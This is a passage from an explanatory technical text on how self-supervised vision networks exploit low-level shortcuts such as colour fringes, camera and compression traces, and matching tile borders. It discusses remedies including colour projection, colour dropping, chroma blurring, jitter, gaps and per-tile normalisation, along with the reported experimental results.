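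Linear evaluation on ImageNet is an imperfect measure. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that models ranked the same on Places205, a dataset of scene photographs, but that is also a classification task. *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines* (2021) compared encoders on a wider range of tasks and found that ImageNet accuracy was not a strong indicator of performance on them. A designer who needs a representation for depth estimation, for example, should test it on that task.

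### Probing current encoders for traces of the camera

Patch puzzles have largely gone out of use, but researchers still study what a trained encoder retains from the pixels. One method is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation to predict a property that the encoder was never trained to predict. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) probed 47 encoders for properties of the camera and of later image processing. Of these, 24 were trained contrastively on images and text (including versions of CLIP and SigLIP), 11 were trained on ImageNet labels, and 12 were self-supervised (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3).

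Most of these properties, such as the make of the camera or the strength of JPEG compression, are the same across the whole image, so they can't be used to tell where a patch lies. But, like colour fringes, they leave faint, fine-grained traces unrelated to the objects in the picture, and an encoder that keeps these traces has not learned to ignore low-level detail.

To test for processing traces, the researchers altered ImageNet photographs themselves. For example, they compressed each image in one of six ways and trained a linear classifier to identify which. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The best text-supervised encoders exceeded 80% on this test and on detecting whether an image had been sharpened or resized, with three options each. Label-supervised encoders varied widely, and self-supervised ones generally scored lowest. The interpolation method used in resizing was the hardest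 property for every encoder to identify.

Camera properties are harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a probe could identify a long focal length from the birds in the picture. The researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data and ensured that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. They also masked the central 95% of every image, which left too little for the encoders to recognise its content. All the text-supervised encoders still identified the manufacturer from nine options more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing, and some exceeded 30%. No self-supervised encoder reached 30%. The gaps between the groups were smaller than for processing, and on some properties a self-supervised encoder did best. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that image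 content would have contributed to the score.

#### From encoding a trace to relying on it

A successful probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the information affects anything else. Ramos and colleagues therefore tested whether the traces influence which images an encoder represents as similar. In one experiment, they classified each test image by a vote among its nearest neighbours. They first gave the test image and the images of its own class the same compression, and the images of other classes a different one. Then they reversed this, so that the test image shared its compression with the other classes instead. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate both times.

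Accuracy changed substantially for some encoders, especially the text-supervised ones, followed by some of the label-supervised ones. The self-supervised encoders were the least affected. Compression had the largest effect, then sharpening and resizing. With randomly assigned processing, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. These processing traces do serious harm only when they correlate with the classes, so a standard robustness test that alters all the test images in the same way would miss the problem.

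The camera test used 730 objects and scenes, each photographed from the same angle with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among other images. Every encoder did worse when the other images came from the same type of camera as the query, and one encoder's score fell from near-perfect to below 85%. The text-supervised group again showed the largest differences.

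The researchers also repeated the nearest-neighbour test on whole Flickr photographs, this time counting how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for a large version of CLIP, 59.0% for SigLIP, 58.3% for MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2. SigLIP and MoCo v3 have almost equal shares, so the type of training does not fully determine how strongly an encoder responds to the camera. The photographs were not masked, so some of the agreement may come from their content.

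#### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders are less sensitive because their training randomly alters colours and sharpness. When they trained a CLIP-style model with such alterations, a probe was much worse at identifying how images had been processed. The effect on camera properties was smaller and less consistent. Random alterations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP encodes less about compression than some similar models, although its training doesn't use them heavily.

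In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the training data. If images of one class tend to share a compression setting or a type of camera, traces of that setting or camera help to predict the class. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They then recompressed the images, varying the percentage that received their class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

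When class and compression were not linked in the training data, a probe could identify the compression hardly better than by guessing. As the link grew stronger, the probe improved and the network became worse at classifying normal images. The probe also improved at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes, so the network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general. The networks shared the same architecture and differed only in their training data, which answers the objection that probes may pick up what any network of that design would encode.

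The choice of layer affects what a probe's result means. In these measurements, a probe could already identify compression accurately from the output of the second of ResNet-50's five blocks, regardless of how the network had been trained. The probe's accuracy fell in deeper blocks when the network was trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept rising when the training data strongly linked class to compression. A trace of compression in an early layer is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, because early layers respond to fine detail anyway. A trace that remains in the last layers is stronger evidence.

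Stojnić and colleagues also measured how much common image alterations during training reduce a network's sensitivity to these traces. They added random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring to the usual training of a ResNet-50 with labels on the original ImageNet. The probe's accuracy fell from 37.3% to 30.7% for compression and from 23.8% to 21.4% for camera manufacturer, but remained well above chance. The gap in classification accuracy between helpful and misleading compression fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points. Normal classification accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%.

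Low-level cues are sometimes worth keeping. Networks trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to their class were better at telling generated images from photographs, a task for which fine pixel detail is useful.

The evidence on causes is weaker for self-supervised encoders than for the others. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that camera and processing traces help such an encoder match two altered views of the same image, since both come from one file. That is plausible, but their controlled experiments covered only training with labels and captions. None of the 12 self-supervised encoders in the earlier study was trained to reconstruct hidden pixels, a task that rewards attention to fine detail much more directly.

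## Removing the colour cue and what it costs

To stop a network from using colour fringes, a designer has to remove or disguise the differences between colour channels that form the fringes. This usually hides some of the colour differences between objects too, so the network learns less about colour, which matters if a later task depends on it.

### Colour projection

Doersch and colleagues tried two treatments. One of them, *colour projection*, removes the green-magenta part of every colour. If each pixel is a column of three numbers for red, green and blue, the vector **a** = [−1, 2, −1] points from magenta towards green. The treatment multiplies every pixel by the matrix

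*B* = *I* − **a**ᵀ**a** / (**aa**ᵀ),

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a pixel unchanged, and **aa**ᵀ is the squared length of **a**, which is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The product **a**ᵀ**a** is a three-by-three matrix of the products of the entries of **a**. Written out, *B* mixes the channels in these proportions:

| | Red in | Green in | Blue in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red out | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
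| Green out | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue out | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the middle column, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is a grey. Pure magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes the sum of the outer columns, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is a lighter grey.

The same happens to a fringe. If red and blue are at level 120 and a shifted green channel is at 100, all three become about 113, and the magenta tint disappears. A filter that subtracts the average of red and blue from green now gives exactly zero everywhere, because the new green value equals that average.

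However, projection doesn't change the difference between red and blue, because subtracting the bottom row of the table from the top row gives (1, 0, −1). If a camera lens aligns red with blue and misplaces only green, projection removes the whole fringe. Any fringe between red and blue survives at full strength and still points along the line to the centre.

Projection also erases real colour differences between objects. A green leaf at (0, 120, 0) and a dark magenta flower at (60, 0, 60) both become the same grey, (40, 40, 40). Reds, blues and yellows remain distinguishable. Doersch and colleagues described the effect as almost unnoticeable on the photograph they used as an illustration.

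### Colour dropping

Their other treatment, *colour dropping*, keeps one randomly chosen channel of each patch and replaces the other two with random noise whose standard deviation is about 1/100 of the remaining channel's. If the remaining channel has a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels, the noise has one of half a level, so the two replaced channels are practically blank.

A lateral colour fringe occurs when one colour channel is displaced relative to another. Dropping all but one channel from each patch therefore removes every kind of lateral fringe, including those between red and blue. This holds even if one patch keeps red and the other keeps green, because the two patches show different parts of the scene and share no edges that could be compared.

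The drawback is that the network never sees two channels of a patch together. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, argue that this makes it difficult to learn colour-opponent filters, which respond to one colour against another, such as red against green. Networks trained on ImageNet labels develop such filters. In addition, a filter that received only one strong channel at a time during pretraining receives three when the network is given an ordinary photograph. Fine-tuning can adjust the filter, but in linear evaluation it stays fixed.

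Doersch and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for object detection on VOC 2007 and reported 45.7 mAP after pretraining with colour projection, 46.3 after pretraining with colour dropping, and 39.8 without pretraining. These scores show that pretraining helped, but not whether the colour treatments contributed, because the results table includes no network pretrained on untreated patches.

The scores also don't show that dropping is better than projection. The researchers judged that the two performed similarly, and dropping's lead of 0.6 points comes from one of the 20 classes, sofas, on which it scored 42.6 and projection 28.4. Over the other 19 classes, projection was ahead by about 0.1 points on average. It did better on five of the six animal classes, including birds (33.5 against 29.6). This could be because dropping does more damage to colour features, but differences of this size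 between two individual networks could also be chance.

### Grey patches

Converting patches to grey also removes the difference between channels, without leaving two of them blank. The choice of method matters even in tasks where lens fringes help little. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Sorting Sequences*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to put shuffled video frames in order. They picked one channel of each frame at random and copied it into the other two, which they called *channel splitting*. After fine-tuning to recognise human actions, networks pretrained this way did better than those pretrained on frames with two channels swapped or with one or two channels dropped.

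All the patches in each puzzle came from nearly the same place in the frame, so their colour fringes were nearly the same and gave little information about the patches' order. Removing the colour cue probably helped for another reason. Lee and colleagues noticed that networks pretrained in full colour had many first-layer filters that responded to plain areas of colour, which they considered a bad starting point for fine-tuning.

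Doersch and Zisserman (2017), in *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning*, replaced colour dropping with grey patches for a different reason. They wanted to train one network on several pretext tasks at once, including relative position and *colourisation*, which means predicting the colours of a grey image. With colour dropping, the inputs of these two tasks looked so different that the network could recognise which task it had been given and compute only the features for that task. They therefore converted the relative-position patches to the Lab colour space, which separates brightness from colour, then discarded the colour and copied the brightness channel three times. They called this *input harmonisation*.

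They tested the networks on three tasks. For ImageNet classification, they trained a linear classifier on frozen features and measured how often the correct class was among its top five predictions. For object detection on VOC 2007 and depth estimation on indoor scenes, they fine-tuned the whole network. The depth score is the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

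| Pretraining | ImageNet (%) | Detection (mAP) | Depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position, colour dropping | 59.21 | 66.75 | 80.23 |
| Relative position, harmonised | 62.33 | 66.15 | 80.39 |
| With colourisation, colour dropping | 66.64 | 68.75 | 79.87 |
| With colourisation, harmonised | 68.08 | 68.26 | 79.69 |

The ImageNet score rose by 3.1 points for relative position alone, even though there was no second task to harmonise with. Doersch and Zisserman attribute this to replacing the noise with three equal channels. The three channels of an ordinary photograph are usually similar, so the new patches resemble one more closely. Detection and depth hardly changed, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning lets a network adapt to inputs unlike those it was pretrained on. The changes in depth are too small to interpret in any case, because the paper gives 80.23 in one place and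 80.54 in another for relative position with colour dropping, a gap larger than either change. Doersch and Zisserman called the overall effect of harmonisation minimal.

A network trained on grey images learns nothing about colour from the pretext task. When the three input channels are identical, each training example changes a filter's red, green and blue weights by the same amount, so any difference between those weights is left over from their random starting values.

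A compromise is to make only some of the patches grey. Kolesnikov and colleagues kept a third of the patches in colour, so their relative-position networks could still learn about colour but could rarely compare fringes. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) describes a similar mix of grey and colour for a counting task, where removing colour entirely worsened results on later tasks.

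None of these treatments removes all information about position. When Van Hoorick and Vondrick tested their network on greyscale photographs, it still did much better than guessing. Vignetting and the content of the scene remain visible in greyscale.

### Chroma blurring

For the jigsaw task, Noroozi and Favaro kept all three channels and shifted each by a small random amount. A random shift of one pixel hides the 0.4-pixel offset in the earlier example because it is larger. Mundhenk and colleagues object that misaligned channels resemble a blurred image and may lead the network to learn less sharp filters.

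Their own remedy, *chroma blurring*, blurs only the colour. It relies on the fact that people see fine detail mainly in brightness and are poor at locating changes of colour. The steps are:

1. Convert the image to Lab, in which *L* is brightness, *a* runs roughly from green to magenta and *b* from blue to yellow.
2. Replace each *a* value with the average over the surrounding square of 13 by 13 pixels, and do the same for *b*.
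3. Leave *L* untouched and convert the image back to red, green and blue.

The 13-pixel width is about twice that of the first-layer filters in GoogLeNet, the network they originally designed the method for. They blurred the images once, before training, to avoid repeating the conversion at every step.

Suppose a colour fringe is one pixel wide and runs vertically through the image. A 13 by 13 pixel square centred on it contains 169 pixels, 13 of which belong to the fringe, so averaging over the square reduces the tint to 1/13 of its original strength. The blur also spreads the tint from one pixel wide to 13, so the total amount of tint is unchanged.

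Wider fringes lose less of their strength to the blur. The steep edge in the earlier example rises over 4 pixels, so its fringe is also about 4 pixels wide and keeps 4/13 of its strength. A difference of 20 levels falls to roughly 6, and the neighbouring patch's difference of about 6 levels falls to about 2. Chroma blurring therefore weakens the cue but does not fully erase it, and a network that averaged over many edges might still detect it. The blur also spreads the objects' own colours across their borders, which helps to mask the remaining fringe. In one photograph of a goldfish, the green fringe along the head took on the red of the fish.

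Mundhenk and colleagues present first-layer filters as evidence that chroma blurring works. Networks trained with it had no filters that appeared sensitive to aberration, and had better colour filters than networks trained with colour dropping. This is good evidence that the networks did not use sharp fringes, but weaker evidence about the faint, wide tint that remains. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide, so a filter that detected such a tint would look much like an ordinary filter for a patch of colour. A more direct test would be to train a network to predict the absolute position of blurred patches, as Doersch and colleagues did with projected patches.

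Objects lose less colour than with dropping. Large areas keep their colour, but small markings lose some of theirs. Mundhenk and colleagues note that some images lose saturation and that colours bleed out of vivid regions, such as the red bow of a ship.

### Rotation with classification

The same researchers also tried to make fringes insufficient to solve the task, instead of removing them. In *rotation with classification*, they turn the whole photograph upside down for some examples, and the network has to predict both how the patches were arranged and which way up the photograph was. Each arrangement then has two classes, so 20 arrangements give 40 classes. Adding quarter turns gives 80.

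Fringes do not show which way up a photograph is, because green shifts towards the centre however the picture is turned. A patch whose fringes place it in the upper left may come from the upper left of an upright photograph or the lower right of one turned upside down. A network that uses only fringes therefore predicts orientation only at chance, with an error rate of 50% for two orientations and 75% for four.

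The network can still infer the arrangement from the fringes, which narrows 40 classes to 2, or 80 to 4. With two candidates, the probability of the right answer is at most 0.5 on average, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss is −0.5. The slope is −0.75 with four candidates, compared with −0.01 for a cue that nearly solves the task. The training signal therefore stays strong until the network learns to use something that shows which way up the picture is, such as a roof or a face. A watermark would also show this, so the method adds the shortcuts of the rotation task to those of the patch task.

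This also explains why the networks Mundhenk and colleagues trained with rotation but without chroma blurring still had first-layer filters sensitive to aberration. The researchers concluded that rotation is only a partial solution.

They checked whether the extra classes were necessary by comparing average accuracy after fine-tuning on two fine-grained tasks, naming bird species and naming car models. Accuracy was 75.04% without rotation, and it was the same when they turned photographs upside down but did not ask the model for the orientation. With the extra classes, it rose to 76.56%.

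Turning the pictures could hardly have helped against fringes if the network only had to name the arrangement, because the link between fringes and arrangement is the same in both orientations. The rise in average accuracy to 76.56% is not clear evidence of a remedy for fringes either, because all three networks had trained on chroma-blurred images, in which little of the cue was left. Most of the gain was on cars, where accuracy rose from 82.07% to 84.23%, while on birds it rose from 68.01% to 68.89%. Predicting the orientation is a useful pretext task in itself, and that may account for most of the improvement. Adding quarter turns and changing the learning rates of different layers raised the average only to 76.82%.

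### Colour treatments compared with no treatment

Mundhenk and colleagues also ran the comparison missing in 2015. They pretrained a version of AlexNet on ImageNet patches with no colour treatment, with colour dropping and with chroma blurring, then fine-tuned it on the birds and cars. They averaged the results over three training runs for each condition.

In the basic set-up, the only other measure was yoked jitter, which shifts all the patches of a puzzle by the same random amount. The full set-up added a third patch, more arrangements, random mirroring, zooming and cropping, a mask over parts of some patches, and rotation with classification. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

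| Set-up | Colour treatment | Birds | Cars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 65.04 | 80.21 | 72.62 |
| Basic | Colour dropping | 62.36 | 79.70 | 71.03 |
| Basic | Chroma blurring | 65.17 | 80.95 | 73.06 |
| Full | None | 68.23 | 83.70 | 75.96 |
| Full | Colour dropping | 65.73 | 82.94 | 74.33 |
| Full | Chroma blurring | 68.42 | 83.58 | 76.00 |

Colour dropping scored about 1.6 points lower than no treatment in both set-ups. Each score combines the benefit of removing the cue with the damage to colour features, and in these tests the damage was larger, so the lower scores do not show that fringes are harmless. All the pretrained networks still scored far higher than one without pretraining, which reached 57.67.

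Birds are a hard test for any treatment that affects colour. Bird guides identify species by size and shape, habitat, behaviour and colour pattern, but a cropped photograph shows little of the habitat or behaviour. Two species of wren or sparrow may differ mainly in their markings. *Feature Dropout* (2022) also uses birds to argue that common colour alterations can remove information that a later task needs. Dropping colour reduced accuracy on birds by 2.7 points in the basic set-up and 2.5 in the full one.

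More surprisingly, removing the fringes lowered accuracy on cars by 0.5 points in the basic set-up and 0.8 in the full one, which Mundhenk and colleagues found perplexing. Colour features should have been of little use for this task, because the same model of car comes in many colours and the researchers swapped colour channels in half of the car images used for fine-tuning. If fringes had seriously harmed the representation, removing them should have improved accuracy. The mismatch between single-channel patches and ordinary photographs may explain the drop, since it would affect all kinds of features, although fine-tuning should have corrected some of it.

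The benefit of chroma blurring is uncertain. The measured gain was 0.44 points in the basic set-up and 0.04 in the full one, and the researchers suggest that rotation with classification had already dealt with most of the problem. But what appears to be the same full combination, with chroma blurring, averaged 76.56, 76.25 and 76.00 in three experiments. If scores vary by half a point between repetitions, we cannot tell from the comparison whether blurring helped in the basic set-up or stopped helping in the full one. The loss from dropping is much more likely to be real, because it is about three times as large as this variation and appears in both set-ups.

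In their main series of experiments, Mundhenk and colleagues list a larger gain from chroma blurring, but they measured it against a network with colour dropping. Replacing the dropping with blurring raised the score for classifying bird species from 71.09 to 72.55. Judging by the untreated network's score in the table, most of that gain seems to have come from no longer dropping colours. The same replacement raised the score for classifying VOC 2007 images from 63.61 to 64.98, so the advantage over dropping is not limited to bird species.

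### Later evidence

In a later experiment, by contrast, adding colour dropping to the pretext task improved linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet by about 3 points. Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, cut an image into overlapping patches and trained a network to predict the representation of a patch from those on one side of it, such as the patches above. The network had to pick out the right representation among others from the same image and from different images.

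A difference between this task and relative position could explain the result. When some of the wrong candidates come from other photographs, a network can reject them because their overall colour or lighting doesn't match. Dropping channels at random in each patch removes the fringes, but it also makes this matching harder. In the relative-position task, both patches always come from the same photograph, so overall colour doesn't help the network choose among the eight answers, and colour dropping has less to prevent. The gain of 3 points therefore can't be credited to the removal of fringes alone.

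The evaluation also differed. Hénaff and colleagues trained the linear classifier on images altered in the same way, so it could adapt to patches with missing colours. ImageNet covers a thousand classes, many of which are easier to recognise by shape than bird species are. The researchers tested the change on a network that already had several other improvements and measured its effect on their own validation set, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other designs.

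Minderer and colleagues later found that a second network, trained to alter images to make the pretext task harder, could make up for leaving out colour dropping. But hand-designed colour changes have remained common in contrastive training, and Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) found in *Planckian Jitter* that the usual random ones damage the colour features a network learns. They trained another network with milder changes that imitate natural variations in lighting, and joined its representation to that of a network trained in the usual way. The combined representation did significantly better on a wide range of later tasks, so each network had learned something the other had missed.

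## Stopping the network from matching borders and patch statistics

A grey patch has no colour fringes, but its lines, textures and shading still continue into neighbouring patches. A network can use these to work out which patches were side by side without recognising what they show, much as people match the edges of jigsaw pieces.

### What neighbouring patches have in common

When a program cuts a photograph into tiles with no gaps, the last column of pixels in one tile comes from right beside the first column in the tile to its right. Neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours, so the two columns nearly match, while columns from unrelated tiles usually differ. A line that crosses the cut is a stronger clue, because it leaves one tile and enters the other at the same height, with the same slope, width and colour.

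A matching border also shows the direction. If the right edge of tile A continues in the left edge of tile B, B belongs to the right of A. *Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision* (2026) describes a network that learned to arrange shuffled tiles of face photographs without being given the correct order. Its loss fell when adjacent tiles joined smoothly. In puzzles of 16 tiles the network had no other guidance, while in puzzles of 49 the researchers fixed 12 tiles in their known positions.

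Nearby parts of a scene also tend to have similar brightness and contrast. This similarity suggests that two tiles were close together, but not which was on the left. It helps little in the relative-position task, because the two patches are always neighbours. It is more useful in the jigsaw task, where only 12 of the 36 pairs of tiles share a border.

A network that could detect exactly which tiles share a border could rebuild the whole grid, except that it might be rotated or mirrored, which leaves eight possible arrangements. But the network chooses from a fixed list of, say, 100 of the 362,880 possible permutations, and the seven wrong arrangements will usually not be on the list. Detecting which tiles share a border can therefore be enough to identify the permutation.

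### Gaps and jitter

The relative-position task leaves a 48-pixel gap between patches, half the width of a patch, so their borders no longer match pixel for pixel. Doersch and colleagues worried that long lines could still reveal the answer. A line that leaves one patch at height *y* with slope *m* should enter the next at *y* + 48*m*, and a network could learn to make this extrapolation.

The random shifts of up to 7 pixels, which they called *jitter*, make this harder. Because two patches can move in opposite directions, a line may enter the second patch up to 14 pixels above or below the expected point, and the gap varies between 34 and 62 pixels.

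Jitter weakens the evidence from a line without removing it. Suppose two unrelated patches each contain one horizontal line at a random height. The heights will be within 1 pixel of each other about 2% of the time and within 14 pixels about 27% of the time. If the network has to count any heights within 14 pixels as a match, many more of its matches will be accidental, but a match still makes it more likely that the line continues from one patch to the other.

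Doersch and colleagues did not report results without the gap or the jitter. *Relaxation Labeling Meets GANs* (2022) gives some idea of what a gap does, although its puzzle solver was built to restore broken pictures, not to learn a representation. The solver placed fewer pieces correctly as the gap grew from zero to 7% and then to 14%. Its accuracy rose significantly when another algorithm first filled in the missing strips. A gap therefore hides the border but leaves enough nearby detail to guess part of what was there. A gap of half a patch is much wider, so guessing across it should be harder.

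### Shortcuts in the jigsaw task

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, described these cues more fully and measured the effect of leaving a remedy out. They first considered feeding all nine tiles together into the first layer, but found that such a network tends to compare low-level textures. They therefore gave each tile its own branch and joined the branches late, as in the relative-position network.

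To keep the network from matching borders, they cropped a square of 225 by 225 pixels, divided it into nine cells, each 75 pixels wide, and took a tile 64 pixels wide from a random place in each cell. The gap between neighbouring tiles therefore varies from 0 to 22 pixels and averages 11. If every shift is equally likely, only 1 in 144 neighbouring pairs touch. Another passage of the paper gives a cell width of 85 pixels, which would make the average gap 21.

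To stop the network from matching tiles by their shared brightness and contrast, the program normalises each tile separately. It subtracts the tile's mean from every pixel, then divides by the tile's standard deviation. A sky tile with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 5 and a grass tile with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30 both end up with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

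Shading within a tile survives this treatment, and in smooth tiles it becomes easier to detect. A rise in brightness of 5 levels becomes a full unit in the sky tile but only a sixth of a unit in the grass tile. A network can therefore still use vignetting to work out which way the centre of the photograph lies. A tile's tint also survives if the program normalises the three colour channels together, and Minderer and colleagues later saw signs of colour matching in the jigsaw task.

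To counter colour fringes, Noroozi and Favaro cropped each photograph to its central square, which cuts off the sides, where fringes are widest. They also made 30% of the training images grey and, in the rest, shifted each tile's colour channels by up to 2 pixels.

The network can also memorise answers. If a photograph always appears with the same permutation, each of its tiles always appears in the same slot, so the network can learn to link each tile to its slot without comparing the tiles. To prevent this, each photograph was shown about 69 times during training, with a random permutation each time, so that the same tile appeared in many different slots.

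Memorised links do not help with new photographs, so this shortcut should make training accuracy higher than validation accuracy. Varying the permutation does not remove cues to a tile's original position, however. The colour fringes of an upper-left corner identify a tile as coming from that corner whichever slot it is placed in, so a network can use the fringes of all nine tiles to recover the whole permutation.

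### What happened without each remedy

Noroozi and Favaro left out one remedy at a time and then fine-tuned each network for object detection on VOC 2007.

| Remedy left out | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |
| Separate normalisation | 90 | 43.5 |
| Shifts of the colour channels | 89 | 51.1 |
| None | 88 | 52.6 |

Without the gap, the network solved almost every puzzle, but its detection score fell by 4.9 points. This is good evidence that border matching can damage a representation. It also shows that joining the branches late is not enough to prevent border matching, because each branch can still encode what happens at its tile's edges and the last layers can compare these encodings.

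Leaving out normalisation hurt detection more, but it raised puzzle accuracy by only 2 points, so a designer looking for suspiciously high puzzle accuracy would have missed the problem. The detection score of 43.5 is below the 45.6 that Doersch and colleagues reported for a network with no pretraining and carefully scaled initial weights, although the two procedures were not identical.

Some of that damage may come from variation in the scale of the inputs rather than from a shortcut. Networks tend to train less well when this scale varies, and this one had no batch normalisation to compensate. Normalising all nine tiles of a puzzle with one shared mean and standard deviation could separate the two explanations, because it would steady the scale but leave the differences between tiles for the network to use.

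The colour shifts made the smallest difference, at 1.5 points. This result does not quite support the claim in the paper's introduction that the jigsaw task needs no treatment for colour fringes. But the table gives only one score per condition and no measure of variation between runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

The remaining 88% accuracy does not prove that the network recognised objects. Noroozi and Favaro froze the early layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels and retrained the rest on puzzles. This network solved 83% of the puzzles with four convolutional layers frozen and 74% with all five. Features learned for classifying objects are therefore enough to solve most of the puzzles, but the jigsaw network may have relied on different ones.

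#### The choice of permutations

The list of permutations also affects how much a network can gain from a single clue. Noroozi and Favaro compared lists by the *Hamming distance* between their permutations, which is the number of positions at which two permutations differ.

| Permutations in the list | Average Hamming distance | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.00 | 71 | 53.2 |
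| 1,000 | 6.35 | 62 | 51.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 54 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 8.08 | 88 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 8.57 | 97 | 49.2 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 99 | 49.7 |

The six permutations in the last row differ from one another at every position, so a network can identify the permutation by placing one tile, without using the other eight. With a list of 1,000 permutations, it has to place several tiles. If the permutations are too similar, though, some puzzles have no clear answer. Two permutations may differ only in the positions of two tiles, and if both tiles show plain sky, the network can only guess. Noroozi and Favaro conclude that a good pretext task should be neither simple nor ambiguous.

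*Self-supervised Learning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2020) suggests using more patches to make shortcuts harder to exploit. Puzzle accuracy fell considerably when the number of patches rose from 9 to 25. But more patches make a puzzle harder however the network solves it, so the lower accuracy does not show that the network stopped using shortcuts. A grid of 25 patches also has 40 shared borders instead of 12, so the network has more borders to match if the gaps are too narrow.

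### Is jitter necessary?

Mundhenk and colleagues doubt that jitter does much to prevent border matching. A convolutional network detects a line equally well wherever the jitter has moved it, and later layers can learn to accept a range of offsets. They also point out that half of the arrangements in the relative-position task are diagonal, and diagonal neighbours share no border. They suggest that some border matching may be useful, because it could help the early layers learn simple features.

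The jigsaw results do not settle the argument about jitter, because Noroozi and Favaro's random shifts create the gap and the jitter together, and the network trained without them lost both. The results are evidence against treating border matching as harmless when tiles touch, since detection was 4.9 points worse without the shifts, even if the early layers gained something from matching borders.

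The diagonal arrangements offer only partial protection against border matching. If no borders match, the second patch is probably diagonal, which reduces eight possible answers to four. The network then needs another cue to choose among the four, so diagonal pairs still provide a training signal after it has learned to match borders.

#### Yoked jitter

Independent jitter also prevents the network from learning how far apart two parts of an object are, such as an animal's head and feet, because the distance between the patches keeps changing. Mundhenk and colleagues therefore used yoked jitter, which keeps that distance fixed.

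The program cuts patches of 110 by 110 pixels in a three-by-three arrangement, with gaps of 27 pixels between them, then trims each patch to 96 by 96. Trimming each patch independently makes the gap between neighbours vary from 27 to 55 pixels, while trimming them all in the same way keeps it at 41 pixels.

Yoking the jitter raised average accuracy on birds and cars by 0.51 points, from 72.55% to 73.06%, and the VOC 2007 classification score by 0.16. Scores varied by about as much between repetitions, so these gains are weak evidence that yoking helps. But if independent jitter were an important defence against border matching, removing it should have lowered the scores, and they did not fall. A designer who leaves a gap of about 40 pixels between patches can probably do without independent jitter.

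#### Patches at different scales

Mundhenk and colleagues also tried to make matching harder by mixing scales. They resized each photograph to 384 pixels and to 196 pixels and put patches from both versions into the same set. A brick wall's rows might be 20 pixels apart in one patch and about 10 in another, so the two textures no longer match directly. Choosing a resizing method at random for each patch makes fine detail even harder to match.

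Resizing does not change the slope of a line or the colour of a surface, so those cues remain. A patch from the smaller version also covers more than half the width of the photograph, so it may contain the same detail as another patch in the set. A network could learn to find that detail at a different size.

With a third patch and the extra arrangements, which included the mixed scales, yoked jitter improved average accuracy by 1.10 points, from 72.69% to 73.79%. Mundhenk and colleagues take the larger gain as some evidence that mixed scales reduce border matching, since yoked jitter alone might encourage it. The argument makes sense, but it depends on a difference of 0.59 points between two small gains.

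Their other results for mixed scales are inconsistent. Adding only the mixed-scale sets raised average accuracy from 73.36% to 74.50% in a simple set-up but lowered it from 75.75% to 74.83% in the full one. Also adding sets of patches from a two-by-two grid raised accuracy in the full set-up to 76.56%. The researchers suspect that the two-by-two patches help the network tell which way up the photograph is, because these patches always include its top and bottom. They are not entirely sure why the mixed-scale sets alone lowered accuracy in the full set-up.

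### Random aperture

Mundhenk and colleagues introduced the *random aperture*, which hides the outer part of a patch, to shift more of the learning to the middle layers of self-supervised networks. They had some evidence, which they call minor, that these layers learn less than the early and late ones. Hiding the outer part of a patch might also make border matching harder, though that was not why they introduced it.

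For each set of three patches, the program does the following:

1. Pick two of the three patches at random and leave the other uncovered.
2. Choose the side of a square window at random between 64 and 96 pixels.
3. Choose a random position for the window that fits inside the 96-pixel patch.
4. Apply the same window to both patches and fill everything outside it with the average colour of ImageNet.

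The minimum of 64 pixels is based on the area a filter covers. In the middle layers, a filter three units wide draws on an area of the patch about 48 pixels wide, so at least one such area fits inside the window without touching the filling. In the next group of layers, a filter of the same width draws on the whole patch and nearly always includes some of the filling. The later layers therefore receive less useful information about how parts fit together, and the network has to rely more on the middle layers. Mundhenk and colleagues describe this explanation as simplified, because information also spreads sideways from layer to layer.

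The aperture also hides strips along the borders. When two side-by-side patches have the same window, the gap between their visible parts grows by 96 pixels minus the width of the window, to a maximum increase of 32 pixels. This probably makes border matching harder, but the researchers did not test it.

Adding the aperture raised accuracy by 1.24 points on cars and 0.10 points on birds, an average of 0.67. VOC 2007 classification, which the researchers had not used to develop their methods, improved by 1.21 points.

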